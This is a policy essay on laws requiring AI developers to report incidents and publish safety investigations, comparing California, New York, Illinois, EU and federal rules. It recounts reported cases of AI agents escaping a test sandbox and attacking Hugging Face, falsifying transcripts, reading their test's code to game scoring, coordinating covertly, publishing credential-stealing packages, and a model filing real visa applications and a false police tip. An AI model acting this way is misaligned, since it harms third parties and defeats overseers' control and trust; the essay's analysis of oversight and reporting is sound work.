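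AI is weakest on independent verification of what companies disclose. Federal inspectors visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, whether or not the owner invites them. Outside testers of AI models usually depend on the developer for access. AI incidents are also harder to detect than mine deaths, which owners can't easily hide. A harmful conversation may leave no trace outside the company's servers and the user's phone.

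AI differs from mining in other ways too. Mine citations recorded breaches of detailed, existing safety rules, so investors knew roughly what a bad record meant. AI has few equivalent rules. Publishing the prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards can also help an attacker, whereas publishing a mine's violations doesn't help anyone cause a collapse.

AI also differs from these industries in scale. Christensen and colleagues' analysis of citations covered over 26,000 mines, and serious injuries were common enough for them to detect a 13% change. Even Los Angeles County had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, which made the effect of restaurant hygiene grades hard to measure. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and the disasters that worry people most may never have happened. The evidence from mines is therefore more relevant to frequent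 harms, such as bad advice from chatbots, than to the risk that a company loses control of a model.

None of the five studies tested the effect of requiring companies to publish their own investigations. Breach notices come closest, since the company must report what went wrong, but these notices mainly cover what customers have lost. An investigation report should also explain the cause, which could help other companies avoid the same failure even if no customer reads it. Comparing companies that had to publish with companies that didn't could miss that benefit, because both groups would learn from the same reports.

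## What the law requires developers to report

AI laws mostly require developers to report that something went wrong, but not to investigate why or publish what they find. California and the EU already require the largest developers to report some serious incidents to the government, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. None of the four requires a developer to publish its investigation. These rules mostly don't cover smaller companies, though older laws on products, data and advertising may apply to them.

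### Laws for the largest developers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only a few companies may currently meet the thresholds in the state laws, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

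Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. For a smaller company, this can be little more than a list of the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in a system card. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change and the justification for it within 30 days. Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would threaten security, but they generally must describe the kind of material they removed and why.

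Developers send two other kinds of document to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) rather than to the public. Large developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. California's public-records law doesn't apply to developers' incident reports or risk summaries. From 2027, Cal OES will give the legislature and the governor an annual report of combined,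 anonymised information on incidents.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical incidents, but only large developers can be fined under the statute for failing to do so. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. A large developer faces the same fine if it breaks its own safety framework. For example, if it promised in its framework to investigate every escape from a test environment, failing to investigate one could lead to a fine of up to $1 million, although SB 53 itself doesn't require such investigations.

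New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Its approach at first differed markedly from California's, but an amendment in March 2026 brought it into line, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. From 1 January 2027, developers with revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

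Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center says no other US jurisdiction requires this. The audit covers a company's safety practices rather than a particular incident, but an auditor could find that staff routinely dismissed alarms, which a short incident report could easily leave out.

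John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three state laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) similarly describe SB 53 as a law under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. But the government can only check what it hears about, and Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents.

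The EU AI Act sets a lower computing threshold and has no revenue test. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. For other serious harm, such as harm to property, developers have 15 days. They state in the first report anything they don't yet know.

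| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| What the public sees | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Safety frameworks | No incident reports |
| What goes to government | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Incident reports | Incident reports |
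| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The Hugging Face attack under California law

California's SB 53 faced its first real test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

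| SB 53's definition | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Theft of, changes to or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury" | No known death or injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Far less than the law's measure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no known death or injury |
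| A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring | Arguable |

The attack fits the loss-of-control category best, but that category requires an injury, and the attack caused none. The attack also partly fits the catastrophic-risk category, which covers cyberattacks carried out with no meaningful human oversight, but the harm was too small to qualify.

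Deception is the only category that doesn't require anyone to suffer harm, so it is the one OpenAI might have had to report under. To be reportable, the deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exception is worded to cover evaluations of whether a model would deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit a software flaw, so the exception may not apply.

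It's harder to say whether the agents' deception met the rest of the definition. METR and Redwood found falsified transcripts, but OpenAI said its monitors' logs were unaffected. SB 53 also doesn't explain how to measure an increase in catastrophic risk. Snow gave the state's view 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence of tampering, so it can't reflect their report.

Officials may also have relied on a simplified version of the law. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but leaves out deception.

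It is also unclear whether the main model, the unreleased research prototype that most of the agents ran on, counts as a frontier model. OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power it used to train the prototype. If it used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 would have encouraged but not required OpenAI to report an incident involving only that model, even if someone had died.

If the attack on Hugging Face had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to file a report, because on 20 July it connected its agents to the attack. It would have had to tell Cal OES the date of the incident, why it qualified, and whether it involved internal use, and give a "short and plain statement" of what happened. OpenAI had already told the public more than that by 28 July. It wouldn't have had to update the report as it learned more, and SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES the power to order a technical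 investigation.

The deadline also depends on when a developer discovers an incident, which can be long after it happens. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A 15-day limit that started at detection would not have shortened the two months the incident went unnoticed. SB 53 doesn't specifically require developers to look for incidents, although large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify them.

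California may soon change the definition. In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The state's official recommendations of 18 November include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These are proposals to the legislature, and they don't apply to the July attack. State officials say OpenAI had no duty to report that attack, but Attorney General Rob Bonta has separately announced an investigation into it.

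### The same attack in the EU, New York and Illinois

OpenAI notified the EU authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), shows that EU law did not clearly require this, because the duty was uncertain at two points.

The first is the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly describe the Hugging Face attack, and lawyers seem to read "property" as physical objects, so on the Act's wording alone, OpenAI may have had nothing to report.

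The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents developers must report, and the code of practice asks for a report if a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to one. LawAI finds this reading convincing because the duty exists to keep regulators informed about serious risks. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

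The other uncertainty is whether the Act covered the models. It applies to models on the EU market, but OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype. The Act also exempts research, testing and development, though not real-world testing. It is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems, as MLex (2026) reported in September. The case for a duty to report is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. LawAI argues that once Sol's involvement triggered the duty, OpenAI also had to report what it knew about the prototype.

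If the code's five-day limit applied and ran from 20 July, OpenAI's first report was due on 25 July. The code also calls for a root-cause analysis, so a company that follows it has to do some investigating of its own. But according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The public had to wait for the accounts that Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside researchers chose to publish.

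OpenAI's other incidents show how much reporting depends on the company's own interpretation of the rules. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office. It did report an incident in which agents hijacked a German wiki, although nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation that report was meant to meet.

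New York's and Illinois's laws weren't in force in July. If the same attack happened in 2027, New York's shorter deadline would probably make no difference, because the state now largely follows California's approach and the deadline would apply only if the attack qualified as a critical safety incident. Illinois's audits, the first of which is more than a year away, could be more useful. An auditor reviewing OpenAI's safety practices could ask why on-call staff let the test run continue after the alarm on 27 June, whereas METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine how well the company responded.

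### An AI toy from a small company

FoloToy built its talking bear, Kumma, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A company that only pays to use another company's model isn't a frontier developer, so the state laws don't require FoloToy to publish a safety framework or report incidents. OpenAI is a frontier developer, but Kumma's advice on where to find knives and matches wouldn't have met SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. Even if a child had been injured, the incident might not have qualified, because a chatbot that gives bad advice isn't obviously out of its developer's control.

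Older laws may still apply, depending on what went wrong.

| Event | Law that might apply | Who would find out |
|---|---|---|
| A toy tells a child how to get hold of matches | Product-defect reporting | The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) |
| Hackers copy customers' personal data | State data-breach laws | The customers, and in some states a regulator |
| A hack seriously damages a listed toy company | Securities law | Investors and the public |
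| A company advertises safety tests it never ran | Deceptive-practices law | Possibly nobody, unless the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates |

The product-defect rule in section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act comes closest to an incident-reporting duty. Makers, importers and sellers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) if they learn that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They must report within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports that conclusion, though a company that isn't sure can normally take up to ten working days to investigate first. The law generally restricts the CPSC from publishing these reports, so a parent might learn of the problem only through a recall.

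FoloToy may have had such a duty once a consumer group published its tests of Kumma. Telling users where to find knives and matches creates a risk of physical injury, but it is uncertain whether the CPSC would treat a chatbot's words as a defect in the toy. The bear's sexual conversations fit the law less well, because the agency deals mainly with physical harm. The duty might not apply at all to a companion app with the same faults, because the Act covers consumer "articles" and an app may not be one.

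Data-breach laws are broader in one way, because they can apply to companies of any size. All 50 states have one, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, but each covers only certain types of personal information. A leak of a child's conversations with a toy might not count if no information on the state's list leaked with them. These laws also concern the company that suffered the breach, which in July was Hugging Face. It reported the attack to law enforcement, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026).

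US securities law covers fewer AI companies because its incident disclosure rule applies only to public companies. They must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The disclosure is public and must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, which is more detail than SB 53 requires. The rule doesn't cover a toy's harmful reply, because that isn't a cybersecurity incident.

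The FTC can pursue a company that hides known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards, but this doesn't amount to a duty to report. FoloToy said it had put Kumma back on sale after a week of review and testing. The FTC could have treated that statement as deceptive if the company hadn't done the testing, but deceptive-practices law wouldn't normally have required it to publish the results of testing it had done.

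California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to send an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. The report must include how often they referred users to crisis services. A high count is hard to interpret by itself because it could mean that an app has many distressed users or that it is good at recognising them.

These laws leave a large gap. Suppose the maker of a homework helper finds that its product mishandles 3% of conversations about self-harm, but no pupil has yet come to harm. The company has had no data breach and made no false claims. Unless the CPSC would consider the software a hazardous product, the company probably has no federal duty to tell anyone, and it can fix the problem without disclosing it or leave it unfixed.

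### Federal action by early December 2026

No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, although some industries have their own rules, such as crash reporting for driverless cars. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would give developers of the most capable models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs of the most serious ones, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

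The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers and set the reporting thresholds, after consulting developers and other experts. It could require developers to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if it injured no one, or set a threshold as high as California's.

Another proposal, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, could remove some existing state duties. It would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

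The White House acted faster than Congress. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. According to Hoefer, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling developers to report any incident with their models immediately and repair the damage quickly.

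That demand is much broader than SB 53 because it isn't limited to injuries or catastrophic harm. But Congress has not passed a law that sets a deadline or a fine for it. When the task force first met formally, a few days later, it made Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, responsible for working out how companies should report incidents such as hacks and breaches.

The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Hoefer explains that they define a "control incident" by what the agent did, not by whether anyone was hurt. The term covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight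 the agent's operator put in place. An event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident counts as a near miss. If an agent compromises these controls mainly because an attacker planted instructions for it, that isn't a control incident, though it could still be a cybersecurity incident.

The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly count as a control incident. The agents' improvised message board might have counted too, because OpenAI had meant them to work alone. OpenAI's responders found the board two weeks before the break-in, so under these practices the company could have told the agencies about it in June.

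The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. These steps are much closer to a full investigation than anything SB 53 requires after an incident. They are voluntary, and a developer that follows them can send its findings to the agencies without publishing them.

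## Arguments for and against mandatory reporting of safety investigations

An AI developer that investigates its own incident can usually keep the findings to itself. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws also don't specify what evidence the developer must preserve. People who want to change this disagree about whether the law should make developers report their findings to a regulator, publish a summary, or submit to an independent investigation. An argument for one of these duties may not support the others.

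### Why a duty might be needed

A company loses very little by staying silent about an incident if its customers never learn that anything went wrong. Buyers can notice that a product has no safety card, but they can't notice a missing report on an incident they don't know about, so the pressure to disclose described in the unraveling argument never begins. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent agent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Hochberg (2026) writes in *Fixed or just hidden?* that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about its agents' takeover of a German wiki for weeks before the press revealed it.

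This argument assumes that developers would otherwise say nothing, which isn't always true. Anthropic told the government about its model's visa applications and then disclosed them publicly. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack on Hugging Face after Hugging Face had made the break-in public, so the report is weaker evidence of what companies do when nobody else knows of an incident.

Another argument for mandatory reporting is that a company shouldn't control what people know about its own failure. The company holds nearly all the evidence, and a candid account could delay a launch or cost it sales. If that is the problem, a duty to report isn't enough, because the company can still write a one-sided report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies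 comply, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Inviting a reviewer doesn't fully solve the problem either. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review of part of its August risk report. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but the public would never see a vetoed review, so the published ones may not be typical.

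The argument for sharing lessons is that similar failures occur at several companies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how, after OpenAI's disclosure in July, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. They probably found them because they now knew what to look for. This is some of the best evidence that disclosure is valuable, although OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary.

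Other developers need to know what happened and why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains that a model may do something harmful for an innocent reason, such as misunderstanding its task, or because it is deliberately getting around a restriction. A simple filter might stop a confused model, but a model trying to get past the filter will look for another route. A developer that copied the filter without learning the cause could wrongly think it had solved the problem.

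Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have a private agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but details of how they use it are unclear (Future of Life Institute, 2025). NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this kind of information sharing, which runs in several directions, from reporting, a formal notice to an authority. A reporting law wouldn't necessarily teach other developers more, because they would learn from the reports only if the regulator passed the lessons on.

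Regulators also need data before they can set sensible standards. CNAS (2025), a US national security think tank, says technical expertise remains concentrated in a few companies while the government tries to catch up. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed to serious risks by waiting. In testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents, Painter (2026) said policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done.

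The data could also help companies improve products, test whether safeguards work and help insurers estimate risks, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). These uses require companies to report in a common format. Hochberg, whose paper is mainly about training AI models, proposes that each report state how long the company took to detect the incident and trace it to its own system, what it changed, and whether an independent check confirmed the repair. FoloToy's statement about its talking bear included almost none of these details.

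### Lawsuits and the temptation to hide

Fear of liability could discourage investigations as well as tests, or lead companies to avoid putting their conclusions in writing. Hoefer notes that a candid account can reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. According to Merken and Scarcella, the US Justice Department could also argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed its AI system to commit a crime.

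One reply is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences if they report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours for early and candid reports. A narrower rule would bar the use of the report itself in court but still let people obtain the underlying logs and question witnesses.

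A broad safe harbour could let a company escape responsibility for harm by reporting it. Suppose an AI homework helper gives a child dangerous advice, and its maker files a report the next day. If the report protected the maker from every claim, the family would lose its right to compensation. If the law protected only the company's written analysis, the family could still use the conversation as evidence. That seems a fair compromise, though it would give the company more reason to worry about reporting than full protection would.

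Penalties raise a related problem. If a law punishes companies for the incidents they report, it rewards those that hide them. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in lawsuits and lost sales. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone discovers the incident, in which case it loses the same $5 million and pays a $1 million fine for not reporting. The expected cost of silence is

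0.2 × ($5 million + $1 million) = $1.2 million.

The company saves $3.8 million on average by hiding the incident. To make hiding it cost as much as reporting it, the government would have to raise the fine to $20 million or the chance of discovery to about 83%. But if a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $1 million, reporting would be cheaper even under the original fine.

These numbers are invented, and some managers would report because they think it is right. But the example suggests that a law should punish concealment more than the incident itself. Larger fines for false reports would help, and so would rules on preserving evidence, which make discovery more likely. Reporting will still be incomplete. Hochberg cites a 2000 review which estimated that 50% to 96% of adverse events in medicine went unreported.

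### Information that could help attackers

A detailed report can show attackers how to repeat an incident. Developers could send the full version to a regulator and publish a redacted one, much as security researchers report a flaw privately to the software maker and usually wait for a fix before publishing it. Hochberg points out that attackers can use the fix itself to find the flaw, by comparing the software before and after.

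AI models, as well as people, might misuse a report. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents read the published paper and code for their test to work out how OpenAI was scoring them. Hochberg therefore argues that reports should leave out details of monitoring systems that a model could use to avoid detection. For example, a developer could report that a monitor missed 30 of 40 prohibited actions without describing the pattern the monitor was looking for.

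Sending all safety investigation reports to one office creates a target for thieves. METR, which holds confidential material from several developers, has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A regulator would need good security, and it might be safer for companies to keep the most dangerous details themselves and let officials inspect them.

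The regulator should also decide which redactions are justified. If the company decides, it can use the security exception to hide embarrassing facts. Disclosing that an engineer ignored an alert tells an attacker almost nothing useful, but the exact wording of a prompt that defeats a filter may be worth withholding for months.

### Too many reports to read

Developers now run so many agents that a loose definition of a near miss could overwhelm any agency with reports. If a company runs a million agents a day and one in 10,000 has a near miss, it would have 100 to report every day. An official who spent an hour on each would need more than 12 eight-hour days to read one day's reports.

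The usual proposal is to vary reporting requirements by the severity of the incident. California and the EU's code of practice already set deadlines this way, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. A developer could report the most serious incidents within a day, moderate ones within weeks, and minor near misses as a monthly count with a few examples. The monthly report should also include the number of agent runs, so that officials can calculate the rate of near misses.

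The tiers are hard to define. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that developers set up severity scores, but lists severity scoring among the areas that need more work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, cites cybersecurity as a cautionary example, because four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the US still lacked a settled definition of a reportable one.

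Harm alone is a poor measure of an incident's severity. The alarm at OpenAI on 27 June involved no known injury or theft, so a system that ranked events by damage would probably have put it near the bottom. A better measure would also include whether the agent got past a control, hid what it had done, or did something that many copies could repeat.

### The burden on small companies

A fixed reporting cost burdens small companies most, but exempting them would leave real risks uncovered. Matias and Zhang point to researchers at the University of Toronto who showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A law that covered only the biggest developers might miss an incident like that, and it would also miss the homework helper, whose users are aged 11 to 14.

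Governments could base reporting requirements on a product's number of users and its risk to children instead of the computing power behind its model. A tool with 500 adult users might need to report only serious injuries. The maker of the homework helper could file a two-page form after any incident that put a pupil at risk, and a company with 50 million users could have to conduct a full investigation.

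A common form would also save money. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A small company operating in several states would benefit most, because otherwise it might have to work out which of several definitions an incident meets while still trying to fix the problem.

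### Principled opponents

Some critics object to mandated disclosure even when the paperwork is cheap. Burton (2016), in *How Dodd–Frank Mandated Disclosures Harm, Rather than Protect, Investors*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that securities law should help investors value companies. Burton sees almost no limit to what lawmakers could demand once they use it for other goals, and argues that the extra disclosures cost shareholders money and make useful information harder to find.

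One of the rules Burton opposes is the mine-safety rule that Christensen and colleagues later linked to a 13% fall in injuries. Burton reports official estimates that imply a paperwork cost of about $17,000 a year per company. Christensen and colleagues found a much larger cost in lost output at coal mines. Burton argues that protecting miners isn't the purpose of securities law, and so doesn't count fewer injuries as a benefit. A reader who gives weight to miners' safety could reasonably support the rule.

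Burton's other example is more worrying for AI. US companies had to find out whether certain minerals in their products came from in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where mining had financed armed groups. Officials estimated that compliance would initially cost $3 billion to $4 billion, yet most companies couldn't determine whether their minerals came from the region. One study found that violence increased, because armed groups that lost mining revenue looted civilians instead.

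A company that builds an AI product on a rented model may have no way to find out why the model misbehaved. A duty to report the cause would then produce many reports that list it as unknown, so the law would have to place part of the duty on the model's developer.

Burton accepts that mandatory disclosure can be justified when it gives investors information they need. His reasons are that the company can often produce the information at the lowest cost, other people may benefit from it, and written statements make fraud easier to prove. These reasons also apply fairly well to AI incidents. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue against consumer disclosures, but their argument, as they define it, doesn't cover reports to a regulator.

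### Two institutions from aviation

Reformers often point to aviation because it keeps learning from incidents separate from punishment. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* notes that the state's 2025 expert report suggested a public registry of AI incidents, similar to systems in aviation and pharmaceuticals. SB 53 instead keeps individual reports confidential. AI could borrow from two aviation institutions with different functions.

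The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential accounts of near misses from US pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA runs it, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation. NASA analysts remove identifying details, look for patterns and send out warnings. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

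An AI version of aviation's near-miss reporting system would need a body that engineers trust and that can't punish them. NIST might fit, since it writes voluntary standards and doesn't fine companies. Together with the NSA and CISA, it already invites reports of near misses, but it can't offer immunity from state regulators or lawsuits. Engineers would also need protection from their employers, because their accounts may rest on confidential company logs, whereas a pilot can describe a near miss from memory.

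Reports from AI developers would be harder to anonymize than reports from pilots. Thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake on a busy runway, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so one technical detail might identify the company. The body filling NASA's role for AI could combine several reports before publishing, or wait until the model was out of use, but either would delay the warnings.

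The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, investigates accidents and decides for itself what probably caused them. It can demand evidence. Manufacturers and airlines contribute experts but don't write the conclusions. The board publishes its findings and makes recommendations that it can't enforce. US law bars the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although people can use much of the factual evidence that investigators gathered. AI reformers want a similar compromise between learning from accidents and holding companies liable for them.

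An AI accident board would need to preserve the evidence, including the logs, the agents' written reasoning, the instructions, the training records and a working copy of the model. METR and Redwood couldn't run the model behind most of the July attack. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their task, according to Redwood Research. A board with legal powers could have preserved the model and tested OpenAI's account.

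Mandatory reporting would also require people who can do the work. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million over six months for projects that include investigating AI incidents, so some capacity exists outside the companies, but METR can't demand evidence. Hochberg doubts that any existing body has both the access and the mandate to receive reports from all developers about all kinds of incident.

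A plane crash is hard to hide, but an AI incident may be recorded only in a company's logs. An AI accident board would therefore depend on a reporting duty, or on whistleblowers and victims, to learn of such incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups among the ways to find incidents, and emphasises that reports should go to an independent organisation.

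### What reformers propose

GovAI's September 2026 brief makes the most complete set of recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify what data developers must keep.
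6. Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

These recommendations address several of the problems in July. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, OpenAI's earlier alarm had no known victim, and the outside researchers couldn't run the main model. The third recommendation would make the biggest difference but needs the most money and staff. If the threshold for "sufficiently serious" is as high as California's, few events will qualify, and if it is too low, investigators won't have time to do the work properly.

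The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would ask whether an agent deceived people, whether copies of a model worked together, and whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour. They would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigations, developers would retrain a model without part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

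That experiment could settle questions that interviews can't, but retraining a large model is expensive. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts. Its proposal is well grounded in experience, including the 44 incidents across major developers that it documented in its Frontier Risk Report. But METR would be an obvious candidate to do the work it proposes, so governments should consider other groups and choose the investigator themselves.

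Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, favour the less intrusive "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53. This approach lets the rules adapt as AI changes, but its success depends on how well governments check what companies disclose. One writer has since moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI and another writer to the California office that receives incident reports. The law affects all three organisations, but these moves don't show that the advice was biased.

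On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had opposed the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models in training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face attack, but probably not the agents' message board, the break-in to OpenAI's own service on 19 July or a false tip to the police. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection of companies' internal systems, but the published request doesn't appear to call for independent investigations.

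Some people suspect that OpenAI's request for more regulation would give it an advantage over its rivals. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI saying that its new safeguards had come at "great cost". Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, said that competitors might struggle to absorb expenses that a company of OpenAI's size could manage. OpenAI would also lose less than a rival from a law requiring the safeguards, because it has already paid for them.

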